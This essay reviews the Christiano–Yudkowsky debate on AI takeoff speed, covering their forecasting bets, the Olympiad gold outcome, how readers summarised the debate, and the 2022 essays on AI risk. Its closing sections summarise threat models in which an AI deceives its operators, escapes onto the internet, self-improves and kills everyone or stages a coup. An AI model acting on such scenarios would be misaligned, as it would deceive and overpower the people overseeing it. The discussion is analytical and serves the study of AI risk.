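Made-up numbers show why this was a good idea. Suppose there are 20 independent benchmarks, and Christiano gives each a 5% chance of breaking upwards while Yudkowsky gives each 15%. The probability of three or more breaks is then about 8% on Christiano's view and 60% on Yudkowsky's, so that result would favour Yudkowsky by nearly eight to one. With only one benchmark, a break would favour him by three to one. Yudkowsky liked the principle but expected trouble over what counted as a break. He also thought people tune their systems to whatever others measure, which keeps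 benchmarks on trend even when something deeper has changed.

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried working backwards from the end instead. Yudkowsky asked what AI would be unable to do before Christiano's four-year doubling of the economy. One of Christiano's answers was passing a serious Turing test, in which clever judges get several tries at telling the machine from a person. Yudkowsky did not expect an AI to pass such a test before the end either, and he did not expect the doubling at all, so they had nothing to bet on.

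Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect if they win. Yudkowsky's bet with Bryan Caplan avoided this problem because Caplan paid at the start, and Yudkowsky owes him double if the world is still there in 2030. It is harder to arrange a bet on how fast the end comes. Christiano tried in early 2022, in the comments under his post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He offered a bet that put a 25% chance on four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, provided both men felt that automation was the cause. Yudkowsky would win early if it became clear that there was no time left for four such years, for example if output grew by 50% in a year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano admitted that this was unsatisfying, since Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

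Yudkowsky made one general forecast, that AI would go from competent to superhuman faster in each new field. Christiano was delighted and asked which field to use. He suggested timing AI's progress from the level of a top-10,000 chess player to a top-ten one, or from an engineer paid $50,000 a year to one paid $500,000. He also offered to guess how long AI would take to get from the level of a median high-school student to that of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would be years rather than decades. Yudkowsky worried that outside board games AI often does only part of the task, as Codex did in programming, and they did not pursue the idea further.

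### EfficientZero

On 3 November, Yudkowsky brought up a new paper describing EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. MuZero, the DeepMind system it built on, had trained on 200 million frames. In the log "Christiano and Yudkowsky", he wrote that the result, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" of AI at its frontier.

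Dividing MuZero's number of frames by EfficientZero's gives a 2,000-fold gain, but MuZero had reached higher scores with its extra frames, and Yudkowsky warned that he didn't know how many it would have needed to match EfficientZero. Rohin Shah pointed out that after 100,000 frames, EfficientZero scored 2.7 or 2.8 times as well as the previous best. Yudkowsky replied that a ratio of scores means very little, and that the proper measure was how many more frames the old method would need to catch up. Christiano agreed about the measure, but the paper's first author told Yudkowsky by email that the team had not worked this out because the runs would cost too much. The pseudonymous writer Gwern extended a line on one of the paper's graphs and estimated a gain of roughly fourfold.

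Christiano did not find the fourfold improvement impressive. His rough guess was that the best methods had improved about four times in one year, twice in the next and four times in the latest. That makes 32-fold over three years, or a little over threefold a year, so the latest step was only slightly above average. He also thought hardly anyone had been working on the problem. The previous record for learning from so few frames belonged to a small academic group's method rather than MuZero, and EfficientZero more or less combined that group's way of predicting the game with MuZero's way of searching ahead. The result would have surprised him if DeepMind had made a similar effort the year before and failed, because he might then have given a new team only a 10 to 20% chance of a big improvement.

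Yudkowsky found this too convenient. If Christiano could excuse a jump because few people had worked on the problem, then the research that leads to AGI might be just as neglected when its own jump comes. He asked whether Christiano's view depended on AGI coming from the mainstream. Christiano said it did, and predicted that anything close to transformative AI would already have far more work behind it than language models had in 2021. He estimated that EfficientZero's area of research was at least 1,000 times as neglected as that. This prediction was much riskier than anything he said about Atari, and far more useful to have on record.

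On 5 November, Holden Karnofsky asked Yudkowsky about the size of the gain. Karnofsky had assumed he meant at least tenfold, and perhaps far more. When the estimate fell to fourfold and Christiano compared it with the earlier gains of fourfold and twofold, Karnofsky expected Yudkowsky to dispute those figures or withdraw, but he had done neither. Yudkowsky replied that the confusion was probably his fault, because he had at first thought the gain was 10- to 100-fold. He said that if it was fourfold over two years, it was ordinary progress for software and didn't challenge Christiano at all.

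DeepMind then published similar results of its own, so outsiders had not really pulled ahead of it. Beth Barnes, another participant, heard from a friend there that the company had tried the main idea earlier, before it cared about learning from few frames, and had dropped it. On 26 November Christiano argued that he deserved credit because the gain had turned out small, DeepMind had kept pace, and it had apparently not cared much about the measure before. He said that if only one of these had been true, he would have moved towards Yudkowsky's view, so it was fair for him to gain when things turned out boring. Yudkowsky broadly agreed and wrote, "you win a Bayes point".

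He added that even in a world of sudden jumps, most weeks are quiet. Christiano should therefore expect to win a little credit nearly every week, and Yudkowsky to win it back all at once every year or two. Suppose Christiano gives a 1% chance of a big jump in any week and Yudkowsky gives 2%. A jump favours Yudkowsky by two to one, while a quiet week favours Christiano by only about 1.01 to one, so it takes about 68 quiet weeks to cancel one jump. One paper therefore couldn't have settled the argument, even if the gain had been as large as Yudkowsky first thought. Anyone who remembers only the exciting weeks will also give Yudkowsky too much credit.

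### The terms of the Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for high-school students. It has six problems, worth seven points each, and contestants get four and a half hours on each of two days. In November 2021, in the comments on one of the published logs, a reader pointed out that Metaculus forecasters gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025 under the rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, a prize target for theorem-proving programs. Yudkowsky doubled this to at least 16%. He was disagreeing with the Metaculus forecast and made no claim about Christiano's view.

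Christiano initially gave a 4% chance that an AI would win gold. He then considered how a very impressive theorem prover would have done at the Olympiads from 2011 to 2020. He judged that gold was probably out of its reach in four of those years and tough but possible in another four, and he could imagine it succeeding in the other two. He had forgotten how often solving four of the six problems is enough for gold, so he raised his estimate to 8%. He kept 4% for the narrower claim that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any one year.

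Under the terms in Christiano's post, an AI built before the contest had to be able to win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, within the Grand Challenge's time limits. He did not insist on the Grand Challenge's rule that the program be open source. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025. This is slightly different, because a program built that autumn might solve the July contest's problems but would be too late under Christiano's terms. A note on Manifold's play-money market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, calls this the largest point of confusion.

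The two men were betting for credit as forecasters, not money. The standard way to score such a bet is to divide the probability one person gave to what happened by the probability the other gave. Each doubling of the ratio is worth one bit.

| Outcome | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Ratio | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 16% | 8% | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky | 1 bit |
| No gold | 84% | 92% | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano | about 1/8 bit |

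Somebody who trusted both men equally beforehand would put 67% on Yudkowsky being right after a gold, or 52% on Christiano without one. By his own probabilities, each man could expect the bet to provide only about a twentieth of a bit of evidence in his favor, so it would take nearly 100 independent bets like it before either could expect the odds to favor him by 20 to one. Christiano said he would have liked a larger set of bets.

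One reader thought even two to one was far too much, because neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed. The bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, and tested their theories only indirectly.

### Silver, then gold

The first serious attempt came in July 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. People had first translated the problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and some of the solutions took up to three days. A commenter on *AI achieves silver-medal standard* noted that human contestants get far less time, but expected the solving time to fall quickly. Christiano had said beforehand that a silver would not change his mind, since he gave a bronze or silver about a 20% chance.

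On 19 July 2025, according to a comment on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, OpenAI announced a gold-level result. Google announced its own two days later. Both companies used experimental language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, this time within the contest's time limits. Both scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The Olympiad's coordinators marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

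The July results met both versions of the deadline, and Yudkowsky won his bit. A strict reader of the Grand Challenge could have objected that it asked for proofs in Lean, but Christiano didn't press the point. The rules of Manifold's market required Yudkowsky or Christiano to acknowledge success, and a reader of Christiano's post reported that the market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

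Yudkowsky had also thought it would probably not happen. Someone who said 50% would have done better than both men, giving it about three times Yudkowsky's probability and six times Christiano's. Forecasts higher than theirs were easy to find. One commenter under the post said 30%. Another had bet the market down from 58% to 40% and thought that was a good bet, but was still far above both men. A third believed that most people in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. Christiano said this made him uneasy, because he had wanted Yudkowsky to be the one with the unusual opinion.

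### What the gold is evidence for

Christiano had promised that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. The second increase is surprisingly large. It is consistent with his 8% probability of a gold only if he thought an early gold was about 13% likely if takeoff was going to be hard and 6% likely if it wasn't. Without a gold, his probability of a hard takeoff should have fallen only to about 28%. He reasoned that a gold so soon would mean that engineering effort and social obstacles limit AI more than the slow, smooth improvement that comes with larger models. In that case, progress could jump when people tried harder.

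He also listed what a gold medal would not show. Theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, so the result couldn't discredit extrapolation. Few people had invested in it, so a jump wouldn't contradict his claim that crowded fields progress smoothly. It also earned too little money for the result to test whether investors put a lot of money into valuable technologies early.

By 2025 the second of these reasons no longer applied, because the richest companies in AI were all competing at mathematics. The way AI reached gold therefore looks rather like Christiano's picture. Two rivals solved the same five problems and announced it within two days of each other, and later that month a third company, Harmonic, reported solving five of the problems with proofs in Lean. Earlier systems had also given plenty of warning. OpenAI had a prover that could solve two old Olympiad problems by early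 2022, and by April 2024 a program could solve 27 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, slightly more than the average gold medallist. AI reached gold sooner than Christiano expected, but it did so after visible intermediate progress. The result therefore seems to be better evidence for the change of mind he promised about dates than for the one he promised about hard takeoff.

Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was far harder than anything it had managed. If the fifth problem had been slightly harder, both companies might have won only silver. Christiano had worried about this, because the gold threshold and the mix of problems change from year to year and AI had four chances to get an easy exam. A commenter who had helped to judge a similar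 contest gave the 2015 Olympiad as an example, because he thought specialised solvers might score 35 points on it without being able to solve the hardest problem. The 2025 results came from general language models, which is more impressive, but they also missed the hardest problem.

Christiano's narrower forecast therefore survived. AlphaProof had solved Problem 6 in 2024, which only five contestants managed, but under Christiano's rule the hardest problem that year was Problem 3, which AlphaProof failed to solve. He had also proposed a side bet on whether an AI that won gold would solve all six problems. He put the chance at 20% and guessed that Yudkowsky would put it at 50% or more, since Yudkowsky expected AI to shoot past human level. With those probabilities, a score of five out of six favours Christiano by 1.6 to one and cuts Yudkowsky's overall lead from 2 to one to 1.25 to one. Yudkowsky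 had not agreed to the 50%, so this doesn't count against him, but the side bet is more relevant to the takeoff dispute than the medal was.

### Mathematics after the Olympiad

Another commenter on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* had objected that proving a major theorem takes different abilities from winning an Olympiad. If so, AI acquired those abilities quickly, since it solved a famous open problem in September 2026, 14 months after the golds. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed in November and was also found with AI.

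The two men had nearly bet on that as well. In September 2021, Christiano gave a one in three chance that a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis before the world economy sustained 7% annual growth. Yudkowsky gave about a 65% chance of a machine proof before the end of the world if the end was some way off, and 40% if it came within five years. He expected little AI-driven growth before the end, so these are roughly his figures for the proof coming before the growth. Sustained 7% growth hasn't arrived, so if the proof counts as automated, it would favour Yudkowsky's view by up to two to one, about the same as the Olympiad.

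Yudkowsky had liked the example because he suspected that AI might become good at proving theorems without being the kind that ends the world, and he hoped this would let him say "SEE!" a year or two before that kind arrived. He also warned that existing methods might suit the problem unusually well while still being a long way from AGI. Christiano said that such a proof wouldn't surprise him much, since there would be plenty of time for one before growth reached 7%. The proof is therefore some evidence that AI can achieve intellectual feats before it greatly speeds up economic growth, but weaker evidence that a sudden takeoff will follow.

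Mathematics is a better test of Yudkowsky's forecast that the times would shrink. For chess, a fair starting point is the late 1970s, when programs played like strong club players. For Go, it is the date Christiano gave for programs playing at strong amateur level.

| Field | Level of a strong amateur | Past the best humans | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 1977 | 1997 | 20 years |
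| Go | 2012 | 2016–2017 | 4 to 5 years |
| Proving theorems | July 2024 | September–November 2026 | Just over 2 years |

These times shrank, as Yudkowsky predicted. They also fit Christiano's "years rather than decades", but not his 92% confidence that gold was more than four years away. Christiano had told Yudkowsky that both chess and Go took decades to get from strong amateur to best human, but his own figures for Go contradict this.

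The table has only three rows, and the choice of fields matters. Self-driving cars, for example, could navigate a mock town in an American military contest in 2007, yet driverless taxis still served only certain cities in 2026. The last row also depends on what passing the best humans means. Solving problems that had defeated everybody is strong evidence of it, but mathematicians also choose which questions are worth asking, so this may be another case of AI doing only part of what the best humans do.

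AI research is the field that matters most for takeoff. If AI takes as long to go from competent to superhuman there as it did in mathematics, it will take about two years, which Christiano would call normal and Yudkowsky had allowed as the slow end of his range. It could go faster, since the AIs doing the research would be improving themselves. It could go slower, because testing an idea for training a better model may take months and a very large number of chips, while a computer can check a proof in seconds.

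## How readers summarised and judged the debate, November 2021 to mid-2022

LessWrong listed the whole series at 198,846 words, or about 14 hours of reading. One reader compared it to a decent-sized novel and asked whether anybody planned to invest in summaries. Bensinger had written a paragraph on each log for MIRI's index, but he called these extremely cursory and didn't plan to do more. He hoped other people would, and he preferred partial summaries that went deep and gave the writer's own view to complete but shallow ones.

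Several readers complained that the participants talked past each other. Issa Rice, who kept notes on the MIRI conversations on a personal wiki, was frustrated that Ngo and Yudkowsky spent so much of one log on how people ought to reason and so little on AI, and wished Soares had moderated more firmly. A reader of the first takeoff log found it too confusing to change their mind either way. Readers disagreed about the tone. The blogger Scott Alexander thought both men were on their best behaviour, "by which I mean boring", while another reader thought Yudkowsky seemed angry and uncharitable.

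### The quarrel in the comments

Yudkowsky and Christiano were less polite in the comments on LessWrong. Yudkowsky wrote dismissively of people who had believed Hanson in 2008 and were then surprised by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. Christiano called this condescending bluster and said that GPT-3 was much closer to what he had expected than to what Yudkowsky had. Yudkowsky answered that being unsurprised afterwards isn't enough, and that forecasters have to make their predictions publicly beforehand. He suggested that Christiano publish his view of the next five years and take the credit if it came true, even if nobody had disagreed.

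Christiano didn't think that would help, because his predictions all felt boring to him. He wanted Yudkowsky to name surprising events and give each a probability of, say, 20%, so that he could answer 5%. If they did this for five independent events and none happened, the result would favour Christiano by about 2.4 to one. If exactly one happened, it would favour Yudkowsky by two to one. Such a list would have told readers more than most of the thread did. The two men did compare predictions on a few questions, such as whether romantic chatbots would earn $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion (Christiano would have been pretty surprised), and they eventually agreed on the Olympiad bet. Christiano also conceded that he had been wrong to claim the high ground over betting. He said that Yudkowsky's "vitriolic" reading of his essay had annoyed him and that he had wanted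 a neat way to show who was right.

The most useful exchange in the comments was about what people can infer from a smooth graph. Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text that researchers use to measure how well a model predicts the next word. Gwern replied that nobody could have told from the scores when a model would become useful. Researchers at OpenAI may have believed in scaling, he wrote, but in 2015 they could not have said that interesting behaviour would start at around a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and become very impressive at around 100 billion.

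Yudkowsky thought this exposed a shell game, in which gradualists point to a smooth measure that nobody cares about and then expect the abilities people do care about to be smooth too. Christiano called the accusation "totally bogus". He was willing to directly forecast the things people care about, including the jobs AI does, what customers pay for it and its scores on any current benchmark. That answers the accusation of switching measures, but it doesn't answer Gwern, because a new ability has no past values to extrapolate from. In Alexander's example, somebody could extend the Penn Treebank trend to predict a particular score in about 2027 and still have no idea when AI would be able to invent superweapons.

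Commenters on the thread also argued at length about whether Yudkowsky deserved to be believed. He had claimed that events had fit his predictions better than Hanson's, and had named Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei, formerly of OpenAI, as others who had made bold and correct predictions. A commenter called Jotto999 denied that this was a track record, since none of the predictions came with probabilities that anyone could score. Bensinger accused Jotto999 of a double standard for also promoting an essay by Ben Garfinkel that listed Yudkowsky's failed predictions, which were just as impossible to score. Jotto999 replied that if somebody says his forecasts have gone well, others may point out the ones that look wrong.

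Bensinger estimated that even a hundred scored forecasts about narrow AI benchmarks would provide only 1 to 10% of the evidence for judging how well someone reasons about AGI. That seems low for readers deciding whether to take Yudkowsky's conclusions on trust, but those who can follow his argument about chimpanzees can judge it without knowing how often he has been wrong about other things.

### Alexander's version

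Alexander published *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* on 4 April 2022. Many people probably read it instead of the logs, and at least one later summariser first heard of the debate from it. Alexander combined the 2018 essay, Yudkowsky's replies, the chats and the comments into a single argument, and invented examples where the originals had none.

To explain how steady progress could look sudden, he imagined an AI whose IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, and when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Much later, people find the right measure and see that the rate never changed. This is a fair illustration of Yudkowsky's point about hindsight, but the lack of warning comes largely from the assumed rate, which the two men were arguing about. If its IQ triples every year, the AI gets from 15 to 200 in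 less than two and a half years. At 30% growth a year, it would take almost ten.

To illustrate Christiano's reply about evolution, Alexander imagined a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the chief executive finally creates one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Such a leap is possible only if the company had been strangely indifferent to profit, which AI companies are not. The comparison persuaded Alexander that the chimpanzee case shouldn't count for much. It works less well if what AI lacks is something nobody yet knows how to build, because chief executives already know what a sales department is.

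He also tried to turn the human case into a timetable for AI. If we count evolution from 500 million years ago and AI research from a conference at Dartmouth College in the mid-1950s, then the seven million years between chimpanzee-like ancestors and humans correspond to about one year of AI research. A chimpanzee-level AI presumably couldn't double the world economy, so this would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. Alexander called the comparison very forced, and the result does depend on when the count starts. Counting evolution from the first primates, perhaps 65 million years ago, gives about seven years.

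Alexander's essay is more critical of Yudkowsky on self-improvement. Alexander couldn't make sense of the comparison with a nuclear pile because he saw nothing in AI research that corresponds to the loss of neutrons. Without such a loss, any AI that could keep improving itself seemed to him already past the threshold. He then imagined Elon Musk with an upgradeable brain, taking a year to find a breakthrough that adds one IQ point. The second breakthrough might come sooner, because Musk is now smarter, or later, because he has already made the easiest discovery. But the growing difficulty of discoveries in this example does correspond to the loss of neutrons, because it could make the process die out.

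Alexander then considered how Yudkowsky might deny that AI would take over research gradually. One possible argument was that no AI could do two-thirds of the work of AI research without being able to do all of it. Alexander disagreed, because there are probably laboratories where interns do most of the work but still need a brilliant professor for some problems. This shows that people can divide up research, but interns have the same kind of brain as the professor, so a machine without general intelligence might still be unable to do an intern's share.

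Alexander's stronger objection was that Yudkowsky had to assume a very particular pattern of progress. AI had already begun to help researchers a little, through Codex, yet further improvements would have to add almost no help until they suddenly produced superintelligence. Alexander compared this to crossing a gently sloping plateau for a thousand miles and predicting an enormous cliff one mile beyond the horizon. There had been a few cliffs on the way, but he thought that predicting a bigger one so close needed its own evidence. Yudkowsky believed that human evolution supplied this evidence, so his case depended heavily on the example that Alexander had just decided to discount.

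Alexander had thought of Christiano as the champion of gradualism until Christiano told him, before the essay was published, that he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Alexander included the correction in brackets near the top, but the rest of the essay reads more as if both men were certain of their views.

Alexander also made Christiano's view sound less dramatic than it was. He quoted the doubling test in full, but then described a slow takeoff as a "gradual exponential curve". An exponential curve has a constant doubling time, so an economy that doubles every four years on such a curve will never double in a single year. Christiano expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. Alexander later joked that both men predicted steady growth, which in Yudkowsky's case would end with everybody suddenly dying, and that the two worlds "look the same until you are dead". On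 Christiano's view, they would look very different for several years before that. Alexander also made a smaller error when he described the Olympiad bet as being about a win "before 2025", although its terms included the 2025 contest.

### What the polls measured

Under the heading "And The Winner Is…", Alexander wrote "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". He was mostly reporting what other people thought. Forecasters on Metaculus gave Christiano's version of a slow takeoff a 69% chance, about four points less than before the debate. Alexander took this to mean that most people agreed with Christiano but that Yudkowsky had won some of them over.

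The forecasters' 69% for a slow takeoff is almost the same as Christiano's own estimate, if he gave a fast takeoff one chance in three. "Paul absolutely" therefore means that they shared his doubts as well as his opinion. The fall from 73% to 69% is small, lowering the odds of a slow takeoff from about 2.7 to one to 2.2 to one, and other news may have caused some of it.

The question is also biased towards Christiano, because forecasters can't earn Metaculus points if everyone is dead. Suppose a forecaster gives a slow takeoff 60%, a fast takeoff that people survive 20%, and a fast takeoff that kills everyone 20%. If she cares only about her score, she should ignore the last case and enter 75% for a slow takeoff. Nobody knows how many forecasters reason like this, but the effect is largest for those who agree with Yudkowsky.

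Rafael Harth surveyed readers under the first takeoff log. He asked them to rate their views before and after reading it, on a scale from 1 (agreeing with Christiano) to 9 (agreeing with Yudkowsky), and got 35 answers.

| | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| Harth's survey, median (1 to 9) | 5 | 7 |
| Harth's survey, mean (1 to 9) | 5.2 | 6.06 |
| Metaculus, chance of a slow takeoff | about 73% | 69% |

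Alexander described the two results as similar, but they agree only on the direction of the shift. Harth's typical respondent began in the middle and ended clearly on Yudkowsky's side, so Yudkowsky led in this group's final views as well as gaining from the shift. The respondents were an unusual group, though, because they had read the third long log in a series hosted by Yudkowsky's institute and then gone on to the comments.

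The log was also one-sided. Yudkowsky spent more than five hours on Christiano's essay before Christiano arrived, and then the two mostly tried to find out where they differed. One reader asked why anybody would have expected opinion to move towards Christiano, who had made almost no arguments. Another pointed out that people reliably move towards a thesis after reading a book that defends it. They shouldn't if they know beforehand what kind of book it is, because they can allow for its persuasiveness before reading it.

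A third reader found some of Yudkowsky's arguments new and fairly persuasive, and taken alone they counted in Yudkowsky's favour. But he had expected better ones. When a view's best-known defender makes a weaker case than expected, there is reason to think no strong case exists, and he thought a consistent reader in his position would have ended up further from Yudkowsky overall. He was still much more on Yudkowsky's side than Christiano's. A survey with one scale can't separate these judgements, and Harth's result probably reflects how much each man argued that night as well as how good the arguments were.

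### Where the summaries put the disagreement

In November 2021 Rohin Shah sent Ngo and Yudkowsky a draft summary of their debate about alignment. Yudkowsky objected to several phrases, the first of which was "His main argument". When the summary came out in the Alignment Newsletter in January 2022, the phrase had become "His argument in this dialogue". This small change made clear that Yudkowsky was answering a particular opponent, which other summarisers seldom did.

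One summary of the log on technology forecasting was entered in a competition at the University of California, Berkeley, for clear restatements of alignment research. It named the two positions gradualism and catastrophism, and sorted a wandering conversation into history, start-ups and differences in human talent. It also applied both views to Gato, a DeepMind system announced in May 2022 that could play games, describe pictures and control a robot arm. A gradualist could call Gato a weak general intelligence that had arrived before a strong one, as expected. A catastrophist could say that Gato had no real generality and wasn't a step towards strong general intelligence. The entry is fair to both sides, but it gives the length of Yudkowsky's takeoff as "maybe even a few hours" and omits the months or years he had sometimes allowed.

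| Writer | What the disagreement was about |
|---|---|
| Bensinger, for MIRI's index | Whether systems like GPT-3 already contained the essential technology |
| Alexander | Whether a wide gap separated tools like Codex from superintelligence |
| Shah | Whether shallow rules of thumb would deepen gradually into real planning, or planning was different in kind |
| Rice, on Ngo and Yudkowsky | Whether people would have a long period to study AI that was not yet dangerous |
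| Author of the Berkeley entry | Whether the nature of intelligence was a reason to abandon the usual expectation of continuity |

These are nearly the same question. All of them depend on whether weaker systems lack something important, and whether adding it would change a great deal at once. Christiano and Yudkowsky had come close to this formulation in the chats, when Cotra described an AI's time to foom as dropping from infinity to either a small number or a large one. None of the writers centred the dispute on economic growth, although Christiano had defined his position by it. Yudkowsky had suspected on the first night that the talk of GDP was hiding the real crux.

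Shah's discouraging conclusion was that the two sides agreed on nearly everything until the missing piece arrived, and so could hardly bet on anything before then. A commenter on LessWrong thought Shah had overlooked one of Yudkowsky's two reasons for expecting a leap at human level. Besides his beliefs about intelligence, Yudkowsky thought leaps were common in technology generally, which implies more broken trends in the years before AGI, including in measures unrelated to generality. The commenter also wrote that Christiano learned most from ordinary technologies, where many people find many small improvements that add up, while Yudkowsky learned most from human evolution. If so, counting broken trends would test only the less important of Yudkowsky's two reasons.

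### The question session

The participants who had agreed to take questions expected to answer most of them on 2 March 2022. Little of the session was about takeoff speed. The longest discussion MIRI hosted there began when a reader, Vaniver, asked why Yudkowsky seemed to speak from one coherent picture of the world, while others seemed to say things that were merely not absurd. Vaniver wanted more people to describe their "mainline", the course of events they considered most likely.

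Christiano replied that he did have a complete picture, but that it consisted of many possible futures with probabilities attached. He thought it answered far more questions than Yudkowsky's did, without resorting to the claim that the future is hard to predict. Shah couldn't see why anyone should aspire to a mainline when ideal reasoning considers many hypotheses. Soares defended having a mainline as a check on consistency. He argued that people who think only about separate features of the future can end up believing in a combination that can't exist, like a number that is both odd and even. Describing one world in detail would expose the mistake.

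Christiano then offered an explanation that fits the takeoff debate well. In his view, Yudkowsky believes in a few strong regularities and rejects any story about the future that breaks one. The person telling the story sees only that its details are unlikely, which is true of any detailed story about the future. A story with ten independent details, each 70% likely, has less than a 3% chance of coming true exactly, even if its general idea is sound. So when Yudkowsky calls a story improbable, his opponent agrees but doesn't learn which regularity it was supposed to break.

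Vaniver added a reason why the two men had found it so hard to bet. Someone may be tracking a few possible worlds that specify some things precisely and leave others open. If asked about something left open, such as a chatbot company's revenue, they can say only that it's hard to predict, and the answer will hardly affect their view. This makes Yudkowsky's reluctance to bet more understandable, but it leaves outsiders with no way to check the parts he was sure of.

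Vaniver had begun his question by quoting Ngo, who had argued with Yudkowsky at length and doubted that further debate would get anywhere, since they would keep returning to the same differences over how far to trust abstract theories. Ngo suggested that people instead try to understand Yudkowsky's view well enough to derive its conclusions themselves, then explain them in new ways that might expose clearer disagreements. This would suit readers like the respondent to Harth's survey who couldn't clearly say what Yudkowsky's theory was. But people who spend months learning to think within a theory may come to find it natural whether or not it is true, so someone who doesn't share it would still need to test their conclusions. Christiano, who had not adopted Yudkowsky's view, published a list of his agreements and disagreements with him in June 2022.

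## The 2022 essays on agreement and disagreement

Christiano was answering *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which Yudkowsky had posted on LessWrong on 5 June 2022. The list sets out in 43 numbered points why Yudkowsky expected AGI to kill everyone. He thought alignment was possible, and that people would work out which ideas succeeded if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. Takeoff speed matters to the list because it affects how much practice people get before a mistake is fatal.

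### The lethalities that depend on takeoff

Item 3 is the need to get alignment right on the "first critical try". Yudkowsky means the first time anyone runs an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence, where an unaligned AI would kill everybody. An AI would be at that level if, for instance, it could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacked. He accepts that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems, but argues that they couldn't learn from a failure at the dangerous level because it would kill them.

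In items 10 to 15, Yudkowsky explains why he expects that information to be of limited use. Developers have to train an AI where its mistakes are harmless and then rely on it where they aren't. A smarter AI has more options, both in the world and in its own thinking, so it may develop faults that weaker versions never showed, such as deceiving its operators. He reasons that if deception appears about midway through the sequence of faults, around half of the problems will first arise in AIs that may already be deceiving their operators. An AI also can't face a real choice between obeying people and overpowering them until it expects to win. Finally, he expects capability to rise fast enough to bring out many of these problems at about the same time. He again cites human evolution, arguing that people's aims diverged from reproductive success mostly in one late burst, when contraception and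 other new technology arrived alongside much faster cultural change.

Suppose alignment consists of ten separate problems, and engineers have a 90% chance of solving each on the first attempt. If the problems appear in harmless systems, engineers can keep trying until they have solved all ten. If all ten first appear in a dangerous system, the chance of solving them all on the first attempt is about 35%. If only five do, the chance is about 59%. A slower takeoff therefore helps only to the extent that it makes problems appear while failure is still harmless.

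In items 5 to 7, Yudkowsky argues that an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop others from destroying the world. He estimates that two years after one group can destroy the world, five others will be able to, and he expects one of them to do it unless somebody stops them. He calls an action that would stop them a pivotal act. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he says that this mildly overestimates the power required and that he doesn't advocate it. He argues that an AI capable of such an act could also kill everyone, while a weaker, safe AI could at best do something like improve public debate, which wouldn't stop the other five groups.

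This argument depends less on takeoff speed than it seems to. Yudkowsky would still be right even if capability rose smoothly for ten years, provided that AI became able to kill everyone before it became able to stop others from building such an AI.

### What Christiano accepted

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, most of them without argument. In agreement 8, on takeoff, Christiano writes that the broader intellectual world wildly overestimates how long AI will take to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable. He thought this was more likely to take years than decades, with "a real chance that it's months". He also saw no strong technological barrier around human level, and thought AI could easily go from doing a tiny minority of intellectual work to doing most of it over a few years. In agreement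 7, he writes that a catastrophe has a good chance of looking like an abrupt coup that people would have little opportunity to resist.

If the step to an unrecognisable world took only months, there would hardly be time for a four-year doubling of world output, so the takeoff would probably count as fast by Christiano's own test. He had already told Alexander that he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. "A real chance" sounds similar, so his estimate had probably not changed much.

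His expectations of the public had changed more. In 2018 he had supposed that everyone would be freaking out by the time AI was incredibly powerful. He now thought there would probably be no strong consensus about the danger until AI already posed a meaningful annual risk of catastrophe, and that even a consensus might lead to a totally unproductive response. In 2019 he had been 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to a challenge of this kind, and Covid had lowered his confidence. Yudkowsky had cited Covid the previous September in arguing against the 2018 essay, so the two had moved closer on this point. This also makes a slow takeoff less reassuring, since the warning it gives helps only if people respond well.

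### Which abilities come first?

Most of Christiano's objections about takeoff concern the order in which AI will acquire its abilities. He thought Yudkowsky's story of an AI that kills everyone with nanotechnology described what would happen if somebody were "magically given" an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it. He argued that in reality, by the time such an AI existed, other AIs would have either killed people in more boring ways or radically advanced human research.

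| Abilities compared | Yudkowsky | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Killing everyone, and stopping others from building an AI that could | Killing everyone comes first | Many smaller contributions can lower the risk, with no single decisive act |
| Very fast self-improvement, and superhuman research in other fields | Self-improvement comes first, as Christiano understood him | AI gets better at both gradually |
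| Decisive nanotechnology, and slightly less impressive technology | An AI may conceal the lesser ability | The lesser technology comes first, and people see it |
| Manipulating people, and doing research | AI manipulates people very well by the time it can do a pivotal act | About the same time, with a slight lean towards research first |

Disagreement 7 matters most for what people could do in time. Christiano expected AI to produce ideas, notice problems with them and suggest changes well before it could double the pace of AI research. He thought that by the time it could double that pace, it could also greatly speed up alignment research.

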